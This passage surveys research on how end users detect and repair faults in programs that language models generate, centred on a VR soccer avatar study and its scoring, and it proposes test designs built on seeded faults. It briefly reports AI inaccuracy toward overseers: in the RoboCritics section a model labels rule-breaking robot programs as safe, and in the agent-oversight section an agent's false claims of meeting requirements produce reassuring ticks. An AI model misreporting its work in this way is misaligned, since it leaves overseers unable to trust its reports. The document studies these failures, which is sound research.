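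Software that has the program's code, as the soccer system does, could also put together a useful set of runs without a question from the user:

- For each arrow in the decision-flow diagram, it could find a run that follows it. Two runs cover the whole lure, one ending in a pass and one in a shot. An unwanted branch would then appear however rarely the program takes it.
- For each distance limit, it could show one run just inside the limit and one just outside. If the avatar reacts to a defender at 4.9 metres and ignores one at 5.1, a player who had two metres in mind has a good chance of noticing.
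- For each destination, it could show the two most widely separated places to which the avatar is reasonably likely to run. In the faulty lure, one of these would be beside the goal.
- It could show the run with the longest wait. This would expose a deadlock, and often a missing branch too, because an avatar that never learned to shoot keeps waiting for a chance to pass.

These rules use only the program and the simulator. They would raise the chance that a fault appears on screen, but the player would still have to recognise it. An unusual run may also look wrong just because it is unusual, so the system should show how often each run occurs.

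### What viewers conclude from a few runs

Viewers have to guess from a handful of runs what the program will do in all the others. *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (Lage, Lifschitz et al., 2019) studied two ways they might do this. They can find the most similar situation among the examples and expect the same action, or work out what the agent is trying to achieve and predict whatever serves that goal. The best examples depend on which method the viewer uses. In simulations, software that used either method generally predicted an agent's actions best from examples chosen for that method.

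Lage and colleagues gave 147 people examples of an agent's decisions and had them predict nine more. In one task, the agent chose treatments for patients whose test results appeared as bar charts. Most participants (78%) said they had looked for similar charts, and only one described anything like working out a goal. People were right 45% of the time with examples chosen for judging by similarity and 33% with examples chosen for inferring goals, compared with 25% for guessing.

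In the other task, the agent moved across a grid of coloured tiles, some of which it valued more than others. 27% of people described inferring a goal, such as reaching a blue tile, and 15% described comparing situations. Those who inferred a goal were right 66% of the time, compared with 27% for those who compared situations. The type of examples made no difference overall. Some people thought the agent was heading for the centre of the screen, despite instructions that only the colours mattered.

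Soccer players probably infer what the avatar is trying to do, since they know the game and have a particular tactic in mind. This could make a fault harder to notice. When the avatar runs to a spot beside the goal, a player may see a reasonable attempt to lure the defender and assume that the avatar would stay closer to the teammate when that mattered.

Teaching methods can be used to check what a viewer has concluded. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) describes earlier systems that show a robot's behaviour in steps of increasing difficulty, test the viewer along the way and give further demonstrations after a wrong answer. The soccer system could pause a replay just before the avatar acts and have the player predict the move. A wrong prediction would show that the program does not do what the player expected, and the system could then show more runs of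 the same kind.

A language model can also describe the pattern across many runs. *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) converted 50 episodes of an agent's behaviour into plain sentences about what the agent saw and did, then used GPT-4 Turbo to summarise them. A study of 192 people compared the summaries with HIGHLIGHTS videos. The agents had to find a key and unlock a door. One did so efficiently, one could see only nearby squares and one acted at random.

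Most people (75.5%) found the text better than the video for understanding the agent's overall behaviour. But when they had to pick which of three short videos showed the agent in the summary, their success rates with text and video did not differ significantly for any of the three agents. For the short-sighted agent, people were still significantly more confident with the text.

Some participants liked the text because it explained why the agent acted as it did. But, as with RONAR's narration, the language model worked only from records, so the reasons were guesses. Six experts who had watched videos of the agents checked the summaries. They confirmed 82% of the points in the text, with partial matches counted as half. One point was that an agent frequently checked for walls around it, and every expert who judged that point rejected it. Some of the other unconfirmed points may have been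 true, because the experts watched only about two minutes of video for each agent.

A summary of 50 episodes draws on far more behaviour than a player could comfortably watch. A fault that appears in one episode out of twenty has a 92% chance of occurring at least once in the 50. But a model asked for the main patterns may leave out something that happened only two or three times. Admoni and colleagues also generated ten summaries for each agent and chose one that was moderately similar to the rest, as a compromise between general statements and specific details. For someone checking a program, a rare event that appears in only one of the ten summaries could be the most useful detail in any of them.

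## Letting users report errors and checking the repair

A player who spots a fault must describe it in a way the model can act on. In the soccer system, players report faults much as they teach, by speaking while they point at something. Kim and colleagues measured whether the repaired programs came closer to what the players wanted. On average, the diagrams came closer, but the evidence that the avatar's behaviour did too is weaker.

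### From a click to a changed program

Suppose that a player is watching the faulty lure, which lacks the condition about staying near the teammate, and the avatar stops beside the goal. A correction then goes through these steps:

1. The player pauses the replay and clicks a spot on the field near the teammate, where an X appears.
2. The player says "Stand here, close to your teammate" and resumes the replay. The player can pause again later in the same run to comment on something else.
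3. The software transcribes the comment and inserts the coordinates of the X beside the word "here". It also adds the avatar's spoken lines.
4. The model receives the transcript, the video and the current program, with instructions to edit only the relevant part.
5. The model writes a revised program, from which the system can produce a new diagram and new replays.

Comments on the diagram work in the same way, with highlighted nodes and arrows instead of the X.

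To fix the lure, the model should add one condition on the avatar's destination, "within 8 metres of the teammate". The model cannot infer this edit from the X alone, because the library's distance condition does not accept coordinates. If the X is 6 metres from the teammate and 25 metres from the goal, "at least 20 metres from the goal" fits it too. The two conditions produce similar runs until the teammate starts near the goal. In this case the player's words identify the right condition, but "stand here" would not have.

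Giving reasons also seems to have helped during the original teaching. Ten players' first programs scored above 80% on at least one of the study's two measures. Nine of these players had explained the purpose of their actions, and seven had described more than one way the play could develop.

### Twenty players and three tactics

Kim and colleagues recruited the players from their university's soccer groups and excluded anyone who had played only in recreational leagues. Half of the participants had played at varsity level or higher, and 13 had some coaching experience. The group was therefore better prepared to explain a tactic than most people.

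The researchers adapted three scenarios from a website for youth coaches and assigned them in rotation. The scenarios were the lure; overlap, in which a teammate runs past the player to receive a pass; and distribute, in which the player has to find an open teammate. Players could carry out each tactic in their own way. In distribute, for example, some looked for an open teammate first, while others moved to open up a passing lane.

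Each session lasted an hour and went as follows:

1. The player watched videos about the system and the assigned scenario, practised with the headset, and read the checklist for scoring the program later.
2. The player recorded two narrated demonstrations and could redo them.
3. The system wrote a program and showed its diagram. The player could make one correction, which the model used to repair the program.
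4. The system showed three replays. If the player still saw a problem, it showed a fourth, and the player could make one more correction.
5. The player scored the program's behaviour before and after feedback. The player also sketched the decision flow they had wanted and compared it with the system's diagrams from before and after the repair.
6. The researchers interviewed the player.

Sixteen players made one correction, three made two and one made none. Kim and colleagues limited corrections to save time, and several players thought more rounds would have improved their programs further.

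The checklist probably raised the starting scores, because it told participants what their teaching had to cover. Someone teaching an avatar at home wouldn't have one. The scripted virtual players may also have made the programs look better than they were. Eight participants complained about these players, and the defenders among them could be slow or stationary. The same players appeared in the replays, so a pass that worked there might fail against a defender who closes in quickly.

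### How the two scores work

The correctness score measures behaviour. The checklist has three or four requirements, and the player gives each one 2 points if the avatar met it exactly as intended, 1 if it did so partly and 0 if it failed. The score for a run is

correctness = points given ÷ maximum points × 100

Suppose a checklist has four requirements and the player gives them 2, 2, 1 and 0. The run earns 5 of 8 points, or 62.5%. If the other two runs earn 8 and 6 points, they score 100% and 75%, and the program's average is about 79%.

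All requirements count equally, so an avatar that does everything right except choose between the pass and the shot can get 75%, even though that choice may be the whole point of the tactic. A fault missing from the checklist lowers the score only if the player deducts points for it under another requirement.

The completeness score measures structure, including branches that the three replays may have missed. It compares the system's diagram with the player's sketch:

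completeness = (intended nodes present + intended arrows present) ÷ (all intended nodes + all intended arrows) × 100

A player might sketch the lure with five nodes and five arrows, with the fifth arrow leading back to the last wait when neither lane is clear. If the system's diagram lacks that arrow, the shot node and the arrow to that node, it contains seven of the ten intended elements, so its completeness is 70%.

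Completeness ignores unwanted extra branches. If this program also sent the avatar towards the goal after it received the ball, the diagram might gain a node and two arrows, but the score would stay at 70%. Dividing the seven matching elements by all 13 that appear in either drawing would give 54%. A player who got the extra branch removed would improve the program and raise this second score, but not completeness. Correcting a wrong threshold doesn't change completeness either, unless the player's sketch gives the distance.

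### Whether the programs improved

Kim and colleagues' analysis of improvement excluded players whose programs scored 100% both before and after feedback. The last row of the table below is calculated from their figures, on the assumption that the starting averages cover all 20 players.

| | Correctness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Average before feedback | 70.28% | 76.57% |
| Players left out because they scored 100% both times | 2 | 8 |
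| Players in the analysis | 18 | 12 |
| Average change, in percentage points | +6.87 | +16.68 |
| Median change, in percentage points | +9.73 | +18.52 |
| p-value | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Approximate average after feedback, all players | 76% | 87% |

If feedback made no difference, an improvement in completeness at least this large would occur by chance about 3% of the time. For correctness, the figure is 10%, above the usual limit of 5%. The researchers tested only for improvement (a one-sided test). Also testing whether feedback makes programs worse (a two-sided test) would roughly double both figures and put completeness slightly above the limit.

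The paper reports the standard deviation of the change in completeness as 36.54 in the results section but 18.52 in the discussion. The discussion probably copied the wrong number, since the results section gives 18.52 as the median. Twelve changes with this average and median cannot have a standard deviation above about 25 unless at least one of them is negative, so if 36.54 is correct, at least one player's diagram moved further from what the player wanted. Some correctness scores must have fallen too, because the standard deviation of their changes was 22.42 and could not have exceeded about 9 otherwise.

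Part of the change in correctness could come from the random starting situations. Suppose a program earns 75% in half of its runs and 100% in the other half. If a player scores it twice, using three new runs each time, the two averages will differ by at least eight points 69% of the time, even though the program has not changed. This variation is as likely to lower the second score as to raise it, so it does not produce an average improvement, but it can hide a real one, especially with only 18 players.

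The completeness scores have a different weakness. Players saw the system's diagrams before they sketched the decision flow they had wanted. A player who had come to accept the repaired diagram might have drawn something similar, which would make the improvement look larger.

Players also rated their agreement with two statements from 1 to 7. Agreement that the decision flow matched their intentions rose from 4.7 to 5.4, and agreement that the diagram and demonstrations were accurate enough to teach someone else rose from 3.5 to 4.6. Both increases were statistically significant, but the second rating ended only a little above the midpoint.

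These figures don't show how well the explanations work, because no group tried to correct programs without them. The study also had no group whose programs the model revised without feedback, and a second attempt alone might have improved some of them. The researchers planted no faults, so they had no count of the errors that players missed.

### Why seven programs did not improve

Seven players' programs improved on neither measure. (An earlier version of the paper gives the number as six in places, which fits its statement that 14 of the 20 players succeeded.) Yet 18 of the 20 players found it easy to correct the system, including at least five of the seven, or four if the correct number is six.

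Deadlocks affected four of the seven. A player could pause the replay and say that the avatar should pass now, and the last spoken line would identify the wait that had failed to end. But the model would have no information about which test was false. For example, the avatar might pass only when it has the ball, the lane is clear and the defender is within one metre. If the defender stops two metres away, only the third test is false, and the avatar keeps waiting. The model might loosen the test for a clear lane, and the avatar would still stand there. Kim and colleagues note that deadlocks are particularly hard to debug when a precondition combines several tests like this.

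The library could not produce a curved run, and the system could have told the two players who wanted one. They could then have used their one correction for something else. Three of the 20 players asked for better ways to describe movement, such as drawing the path.

The two repairs that removed wanted branches resulted from a shortcut taken during the study. Kim and colleagues designed the system to give the model the original demonstrations along with each correction, but they left the videos out when players commented on replays, to make the repair faster. A comment such as "pass back when he comes at you" makes sense to someone who remembers that the player also taught a shot. Without the demonstration, the model could treat the comment as a description of the whole tactic and delete the shot. Restoring the videos might prevent this, but players would have to wait longer.

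These failures may explain why completeness improved more clearly than correctness. A missing node or arrow is easy to point out and can be easy to add. But a program can contain every node and arrow the player wanted and still stop at the first wait because one number is wrong.

### How often people correct a wrong program

The soccer study cannot show how many faults players failed to report. An earlier experiment with beginners gives a rough idea, because it included only tasks on which GPT-3.5's first program was faulty. In *IntelliExplain* (Yan, LaToza and Yao, 2024), 20 undergraduates used the model to answer ten database questions and solve ten small Python problems. Nearly all had taken an introductory Python course, but 18 had no experience with databases.

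Ten of the students used an ordinary chatbot. The other ten used IntelliExplain, which runs the program, explains it in plain language and asks whether it is correct. For database questions, the explanation is a new question written from the code. In one case, the student had to count left-handed winners of a tennis tournament. The new question asked for left-handed winners whose opponents were not left-handed, which revealed an unwanted condition in the program. For Python problems, the explanation is a short description of what the program does.

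The table shows what happens to 100 wrong programs in each group. The middle column is an estimate, calculated by multiplying the share of conversations with a correction by the share of corrections that were accurate.

| | Received a correction | Received an accurate correction | Ended up right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database, chatbot | 52 | 20 | 10 |
| Database, IntelliExplain | 57 | 30 | 22 |
| Python, chatbot | 66 | 28 | 26 |
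| Python, IntelliExplain | 97 | 62 | 52 |

Students using IntelliExplain ended up with about twice as many correct programs and needed less time. But most of the database programs were still wrong at the end, and 43 out of 100 never received a correction. The students had either accepted these programs or given up on them.

The students offered a correction for almost every wrong Python program because they had test cases with the expected results. Seven of the ten looked at the results first and read the explanation closely only when a test had failed. The database questions came without expected answers, so students had to judge for themselves whether a result was plausible, as soccer players must when they watch a replay.

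The explanations described the code accurately in all 20 tasks, but the error was apparent from only five of the ten rewritten questions and seven of the ten Python descriptions. The proportions were similar in a larger sample that Yan and colleagues checked themselves. A short summary can leave out the faulty detail, as the label "move to the side" does in the soccer diagram.

Some students who used the ordinary chatbot asked it to show the program running step by step. GPT-3.5 couldn't run the code, so it wrote out what a run might look like, and sometimes ended with the expected answer instead of the one the code would produce. Students who relied on these imagined runs were often misled. A soccer replay avoids this problem because the simulator actually runs the program.

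Students using IntelliExplain could try again if a correction failed. One student identified an error correctly, but the model fixed it only after the student rephrased the feedback. A soccer player whose comment the model misinterpreted usually could not try again.

The success rates are out of date. GPT-4 already solved five of the 20 tasks without help, and current models would make fewer such mistakes. For a pilot test of IntelliExplain with GPT-4, the researchers removed the tasks that GPT-4 could solve unaided. The only participant fixed 30% of the remaining database programs and 50% of the remaining Python programs. A better model therefore leaves users with fewer errors, but those errors may be just as hard to find.

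### Having software look for errors first

Software can find some faults without the user's help. Kim, White and colleagues (2026), in *RoboCritics*, tested this with a robot arm whose programs GPT-4o writes from a conversation. Five automatic checks, which the researchers call critics, examine a simulated run for:

- collisions between the gripper and objects
- parts of the arm that move too fast
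- rapid movement in the direction of the gripper's fingers, which could stab someone
- gaps between parts of the arm that could trap a hand
- use of too much of the workspace

The speed check, for example, measures how far each part of the arm moves between successive moments and divides that distance by the time elapsed. If a part moves 6 centimetres in 0.05 seconds, its speed is 1.2 metres per second. This exceeds the recommended limit of 1 metre per second, so the user gets a warning and a suggestion to slow the robot down. When the user presses "Fix", the system sends both to the language model, which revises the program. The user can then read the new code and run it again.

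The checks have to examine a run because giving the model the rules is not enough. When Kim, White and colleagues put the rules into the model's instructions, it often labelled a program safe when the program still broke them. Programs averaged 6.3 out of 10 with the rules in the instructions and 7.7 with the external checks. The number of attempts may explain part of this difference, since the model stopped after two or three with the instructions but used all five with the checks.

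The researchers then gave 18 people three tasks, such as sorting apples by ripeness. Half had the checks and half did not.

| Average score out of 10 | With checks | Without checks | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recycling | 6.78 | 5.56 | 0.026 |
| Sorting | 6.67 | 5.44 | 0.027 |
| Preparing breakfast | 5.56 | 3.89 | 0.221 |

The scores came from the same five checks, with 2 points for each check that found no problem and 1 for a warning. One group could therefore see and fix what the researchers were measuring. The scores also don't measure whether the robot did its job, so an arm that never moved would presumably get close to full marks.

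Automatic repairs can interfere with the task. One participant described a robot that got stuck trying not to hit an object, when the sensible solution was to move over it. Another admitted pressing the buttons without analysing the changes, assuming the program would work if the code had been fixed. Three participants preferred to type at least some corrections themselves because this gave them more control.

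An automatic fix for deadlocks would carry the same risk in soccer. Deleting the test for a defender within one metre would end the deadlock, but the avatar would then pass before luring the defender away. The software should report which test is false and let the player choose a new distance.

Running a program can also help the model fix it before anyone has to judge the result. *Retrieval-grounded robot program generation and simulation-based correction via Model Context Protocol* (2026) presents a system for industrial robots that runs each program in a simulated workstation and uses the errors to guide the next attempt. Some of these errors appeared only when the program ran. But engineers had prepared the workstation and tools, and tests like these can find only faults that someone has defined.

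### Checking what a repair changed

After a repair, the user needs to know whether the model made the requested change and whether it changed anything else. Some students in Yan and colleagues' study made wrong corrections because they missed small differences between the old and new explanations. The researchers suggest highlighting these differences.

Software could do this for the soccer diagrams by comparing the nodes and arrows in the old and new versions. If a player asks for a different running position and the new diagram no longer contains "shoot", the system could show the missing node in red and ask whether to keep the change. This would have given the two players who lost branches a chance to reject the repair. A change to a destination or distance might leave the diagram unchanged, so the system would also have to list the old and new values.

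Another option is to ask users about each repair separately. In *A Human-in-the-loop Approach to Robot Action Replanning through LLM Common-Sense Reasoning* (2025), ten people improved a robot's plan for cleaning a tray. The initial plan covered only the top part, and participants could extend it to the whole surface however they liked. After each change, they rated how well it matched their request as "satisfied", "quite satisfied" or "not satisfied". The experimenter then compared requests with plans to find the cause of any dissatisfaction. Unlike a before-and-after score for the whole program, ratings like these could distinguish a soccer player who asked for the wrong change from one whose request the model misunderstood.

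More rounds of feedback may not help if each repair adds something unnecessary. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) tested this with robots that learn which features of a movement matter to the user. Participants made a series of corrections, and the robot updated what it had learned after each one. With older methods, performance declined because the robots kept adding irrelevant features. A new method, FLEX, learned what the user wanted and maintained its performance.

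These robots learn numerical preferences rather than programs, but a soccer program could accumulate unnecessary conditions in a similar way. Each X a player marks is some distance from the teammate, the defender and the goal, and the model might add a condition for each distance. After several corrections, the program could contain distance limits that fit the situations the player had seen but could not all be met when the teammate starts somewhere else. If the avatar had to wait until all of them were met, it would deadlock.

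## Testing whether explanations help users catch errors

Kim and colleagues did not know how many faults the soccer players' programs contained, so they could not count the ones the players missed. To count missed faults, researchers need programs whose faults they know in advance. They also need correct programs, because otherwise a participant who rejects everything would get a perfect score.

### A test built around the lure

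Researchers can produce such programs by seeding faults, which means putting errors into correct programs on purpose. In a soccer tactic, a change is a fault only if it goes against what the player wanted. The researchers would therefore first have to repair each player's program, over as many rounds as necessary, until the player and someone who can read the code both consider it right. They could then make copies with one fault each. For the lure, the five kinds of mislearned behaviour might look like this:

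- Dropped constraint: the avatar no longer has to stay near the teammate.
- Wrong threshold: "near the teammate" means within 20 metres instead of 8.
- Missing branch: the avatar can pass but never shoots.
- Unwanted extra branch: the avatar sometimes runs towards the goal after it receives the ball.
- Deadlock: the avatar passes or shoots only when a defender is within one metre, which never happens.

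Each player would judge a mix of faulty and unaltered copies. Only one of two groups would get an explanation, but both would watch the same replays so that neither sees more revealing runs. In a test of narration, the comparison group would watch silent replays with the same pauses, because a pause alone gives a player time to look around the field.

The researchers would keep three scores:

- For detecting, the player accepts or rejects each program.
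- For locating, the player points to the part of the diagram or the moment in the replay where the program goes wrong.
- For repairing, the player describes a correction and the system rewrites the program. The researchers then run the new version and the original correct one in hundreds of situations, which shows whether the fault is gone and whether the repair broke anything else.

Players who miss a fault can't locate or repair it. After recording each player's decision about whether a program is faulty, the researchers could reveal which programs were faulty and have everyone try to locate and repair the faults. A poor repair score would then reflect trouble with repairs rather than a missed fault.

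Such a test needs more people than most studies in this field have had. Suppose that players reject 60% of faulty programs without an explanation and 80% with one. Researchers would need about 80 judgements of faulty programs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference. If each player judges four, that means at least 20 players per group, and probably more, because one person's answers tend to be similar.

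The share of faulty programs also affects how people behave. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 people watched an AI tool draw ten diagrams, of which one, three or five were wrong. They then bid for the chance to use the tool on tasks that paid 50 cents each. The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. If half of the programs in a soccer test are faulty, players will probably trust them less than they would trust a program at home.

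Warnings also affect what a test can measure. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, surveyed marketing and sales professionals, who resemble end users more closely than programmers do. They showed participants plain-language explanations of AI-written analyses, reminded them repeatedly that the AI often makes mistakes, and asked them to find some. This measures how well people find errors when they are looking for them. Researchers would have to leave out the reminders to learn whether people would look at all.

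### Catching more faults or only rejecting more programs

A hit is when a user rejects a faulty program, and a false alarm is when a user rejects a correct one. Suppose an explanation raises the hit rate from 60% to 80% but also raises the false alarm rate from 20% to 40%. Users may have become more willing to reject any program without getting better at spotting errors.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study such decisions, has a measure that separates the two possibilities. It is called d′ (pronounced "d prime"):

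d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half of the curve lies below the middle, so z(50%) is 0. z(80%) is 0.84 and z(20%) is −0.84. A d′ of 0 means users reject correct programs as often as faulty ones, and higher values mean users are better at telling the two apart.

Without the explanation, d′ is 0.253 − (−0.842), or about 1.10. With it, d′ is 0.842 − (−0.253), also about 1.10. The explanation has made users more likely to report an error, but no better at telling faulty programs from correct ones. The table shows two other possible results.

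| | Hits | False alarms | d′ | Right answers if half the programs are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60% | 20% | 1.10 | 70% |
| Users become more suspicious | 80% | 40% | 1.10 | 70% |
| Users become more trusting | 40% | 9% | 1.09 | 66% |
| Users become more discerning | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 80% |

Greater suspicion can still be worthwhile, depending on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose 20 of 100 programs are faulty. The more suspicious users catch 16 of these instead of 12, but they also reject 32 good programs instead of 16. For a robot that delivers medication, catching four more faulty programs may justify rejecting 16 more good ones. In the soccer system, a false alarm leads to an unnecessary repair, and repairs removed branches that two players wanted. A one-sentence warning that the program may be wrong might make users just as suspicious as an elaborate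 explanation would, so a good test would include a group that gets only the warning.

The formula for d′ assumes that the evidence follows a bell curve with the same spread for faulty and correct programs. It has no finite value when either rate is exactly 0% or 100%, which happens easily if each group judges only a few programs.

### Where people go wrong when they check

The existing study closest to such a test involved people who can read code. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people with at least basic knowledge of Python completed six small programming tasks with an AI agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it contained a seeded fault that made the automatic checks fail, and in two it contained a silent defect, a fault the checks did not catch. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

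Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which there was a result, or 39%. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each attempt got:

| Stage | Attempts that reached it, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the automatic checks | 65 |
| Checked something related to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
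| Fixed it | 26 |

Two more participants fixed the defect by editing the code without a targeted test.

The largest drop was between the people who checked the program at all and those who checked something relevant. In one task, the program had to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but the agent's version ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily reveal this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. Most people therefore needed to know which case to try, rather than encouragement to check more, and a diagram or a well-chosen replay could show them. Showing the right case would not always be enough, because five people produced the decisive evidence and still did not see what it meant.

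Participants' confidence was a poor predictor of whether they had fixed a defect. In 34 of the 43 attempts that left a defect in place, they rated their confidence that the program met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. Participants who fixed one defect and missed the other rated their thoroughness, out of 5, almost a point higher on average for the one they fixed. They may have felt more thorough because they had found a defect.

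A visible failure seems to have made people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with failing checks, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Those 11 tasks came from six people, so the size of the drop is uncertain. If the effect is real, a player who has just watched replays of two good runs may be less alert when the third run is bad.

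These results apply only partly to soccer players. Beginners in Python fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, and a player who cannot read code at all has even less information to work with. But a player can watch the avatar and already knows the tactic, whereas these participants had to learn each task's requirements from a page of instructions. All participants used the same interface, so the study shows where an explanation could help but does not test whether one does.

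### Explaining a failure that people already know about

Several experiments with explanations don't test whether users detect errors, because the participants know that something has gone wrong. This was true in the tests of RONAR's narration and ASQ-IT's queries, and in *XAI for Coding Agent Failures* (Joshi, 2026). Joshi collected 32 failed runs of an AI coding agent and built a system that explains each one with a diagram of the steps, a statement of the cause and a list of suggested fixes. Ten software developers and ten people from fields such as design and product management each studied three failures, one with only the raw record of the run, one with the raw record and a general chatbot's explanation, and one with the new system's report.

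| | Raw record | With a chatbot's explanation | With the system's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct cause, technical participants | 42% | 68% | 89% |
| Correct cause, non-technical participants | 18% | 52% | 76% |
| Quality of proposed fix (1–5), technical | 2.6 | 3.4 | 4.3 |
| Quality of proposed fix (1–5), non-technical | 1.4 | 2.8 | 3.8 |

The gain for non-technical people is large, and they took only about a third as long as with the raw record. But the report stated the cause and suggested fixes, so participants could do well by repeating it. The experiment shows that people without a technical background can understand and use a diagnosis, but not that they could reach one themselves or notice a wrong one. Joshi's software classified the cause correctly for 26 of the 32 failures, so someone who trusted every report would sometimes repeat a mistake.

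Software can recognise a deadlock, so a report like this could help a soccer player with one. It could not help with the missing condition about the teammate, because no step of that program fails.

*Follow the Successful Herd* (Brachman, Pan and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment on repair that likewise did not require participants to detect errors. The system turned a sentence into a workflow, a small program in which an event in one application triggers actions in others, such as saving a file whenever a message arrives. The 252 participants, recruited online, saw a picture of the workflow they had to produce and had up to five attempts to describe it. The system moved them on as soon as they succeeded.

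One group had no explanations, and the other six had different kinds. Some explanations showed how the system had interpreted the sentence, by highlighting the words it had used or listing other components it had considered. Others suggested words to add or remove, based on earlier users' attempts at the same workflow. People who saw suggestions for words to add repaired their workflows significantly more often than people who saw highlighted words, alternative components or words to remove. Brachman and colleagues report no significant differences between any kind of explanation and no explanation.

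The groups did not differ in how well they understood the system either. An explanation can apparently help people repair a program without teaching them how it works, as long as it tells them what to try next. A soccer player who wants the avatar to stay closer to a teammate might benefit from seeing how other players phrased similar corrections. But the workflow suggestions came from people with exactly the same goal, and a player who has their own version of a tactic may have no one to copy.

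### The case that explanations persuade

Much stronger evidence comes from an experiment with factual questions. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people eight questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from a fictional AI system that was wrong half the time. Each answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

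When people saw an explanation without sources, they agreed with 78% of right answers, compared with 67% when they saw only the answer. But they also agreed with more wrong answers, 83% compared with 78%. The d′ values in the table are calculated from the averages, with rejecting a wrong answer counted as a hit and rejecting a right one as a false alarm.

| What came with the answer | Wrong answers rejected (hits) | Right answers rejected (false alarms) | d′ |
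|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 22% | 33% | −0.33 |
| Explanation | 17% | 22% | −0.17 |
| Sources | 32% | 27% | 0.15 |
| Explanation and sources | 23% | 20% | 0.10 |

A negative d′ means that people rejected right answers more often than wrong ones. The researchers deliberately chose questions that most people had got wrong in a pilot study, so the wrong answers tended to sound more plausible. With explanations, d′ moved slightly towards zero, but the clearer change is that people rejected fewer answers overall, both right and wrong. Their average confidence when the AI was wrong also rose, from 4.9 to 5.5 out of 7.

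Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One gave yes as the answer to the question about Brazil, then gave the population as 213 million out of 430 million, about half. People agreed with wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation was inconsistent and 83% when it was consistent. The contradictions arose by chance in a few questions, so those questions may also have been easier to judge. Still, 19 participants wrote that contradictions had made them disagree with the AI.

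A soccer player should be harder to mislead than the participants, who had no intention of their own to check the answers against and could not watch anything happen. The result about contradictions probably carries over better, since the narration can contradict what the player sees. If a language model rewrote the narration to match what happened on the field, the player would lose that clue and the program would still be wrong.

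Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, found signs of the same problem with computer-use agents, AI systems that operate a web browser on a person's behalf. They asked people to judge answers that an agent had found online, such as how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In an exploratory study, 12 people used three kinds of summary:

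- With a flowchart of the agent's actions, they judged 39% of the wrong answers correctly.
- With a short text linked to screenshots, they judged 52% correctly.
- With a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, they judged 65% correctly.

People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. Decision-flow diagrams could have the same problem, since a sequence of steps can look sensible even when one of them contains a bad decision. But the tasks differed between formats, so the flowchart's may have been harder. The flowchart also showed only one run, without the alternatives that a decision-flow diagram includes.

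The researchers then built an interface around the checklist and compared it with the agent's ordinary record of its actions. Twelve new participants judged four answers with each, two right and two wrong. Their accuracy rose from 73% to 77%. The published averages for time and confidence make it possible to work out how many judgements of each kind there were:

| | Ordinary record | Checklist interface |
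|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected (hits) | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected (false alarms) | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average confidence after accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Average time to reject a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |

People caught the same number of errors with each interface. They raised two false alarms with the ordinary record and none with the checklist, which accounts for the whole gain in accuracy. Without false alarms, d′ has no finite value, but one common correction gives about 1.4 for the ordinary record and 2.2 for the checklist. This apparently large improvement comes from two answers. If the interface made no difference, both false alarms would fall under the same interface about half the time.

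The rise in confidence among people who missed an error is more worrying. The researchers had prepared the checklist from the agent's account of its work, so a requirement got a green tick even when the agent wrongly claimed to have met it. Narration that a language model writes into a soccer program has the same weakness, because the model that misunderstood the player also writes the reassurance.

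Changing how people supervise such agents may not help much either. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites a comparison in which the method of supervision had more effect on how many problematic actions users encountered than on how well they could correct them.

A program's output can persuade users even without an explanation. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier research in which spreadsheet users were far more likely to accept a wrong value than to reject a right one. Just seeing the spreadsheet produce values made them more confident in it. A replay in which the avatar runs smoothly and passes cleanly could have a similar effect. The paper also describes programmers who check a language model's code only by asking the model to explain it.

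### The case that explanations make checking cheap

A user who accepts a wrong program may have reasonably decided not to check it, because checking takes effort and they expected the program to be right. On this view, an explanation helps if it makes faults quicker to find. For example, a spoken line that includes the distance limit could spare a player dozens of replays.

The sources in Kim, Vaughan and colleagues' experiment gave people this kind of opportunity. When the AI was wrong, people who clicked on a source answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who had sources but did not click. Those who clicked may have been more careful anyway. Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a source, so a check that users have to start themselves is less reliable than one that happens in front of them.

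Researchers have built tools on this principle for spreadsheets and databases. *ColDeco* presents a tool that shows how an AI-written spreadsheet program reaches its results. It splits the calculation into helper columns, one for each intermediate step, and selects rows that represent interesting cases. If a program is meant to sort people by surname, a helper column could show that it reads "Ana de la Cruz" as having the surname "Cruz", and a table of selected rows could show that name near the top instead of on row 800. In the study, 24 people used the tool to verify programs written by a language model. *Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors* (2024) compares ways to find and repair errors in database queries in a controlled study.

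A helper column closely resembles a narrated value in the soccer system, and a selected row closely resembles a replay chosen to show an unusual situation. But a spreadsheet user can look at many rows at once and reread them, while a player has to watch replays one at a time and remember what happened.

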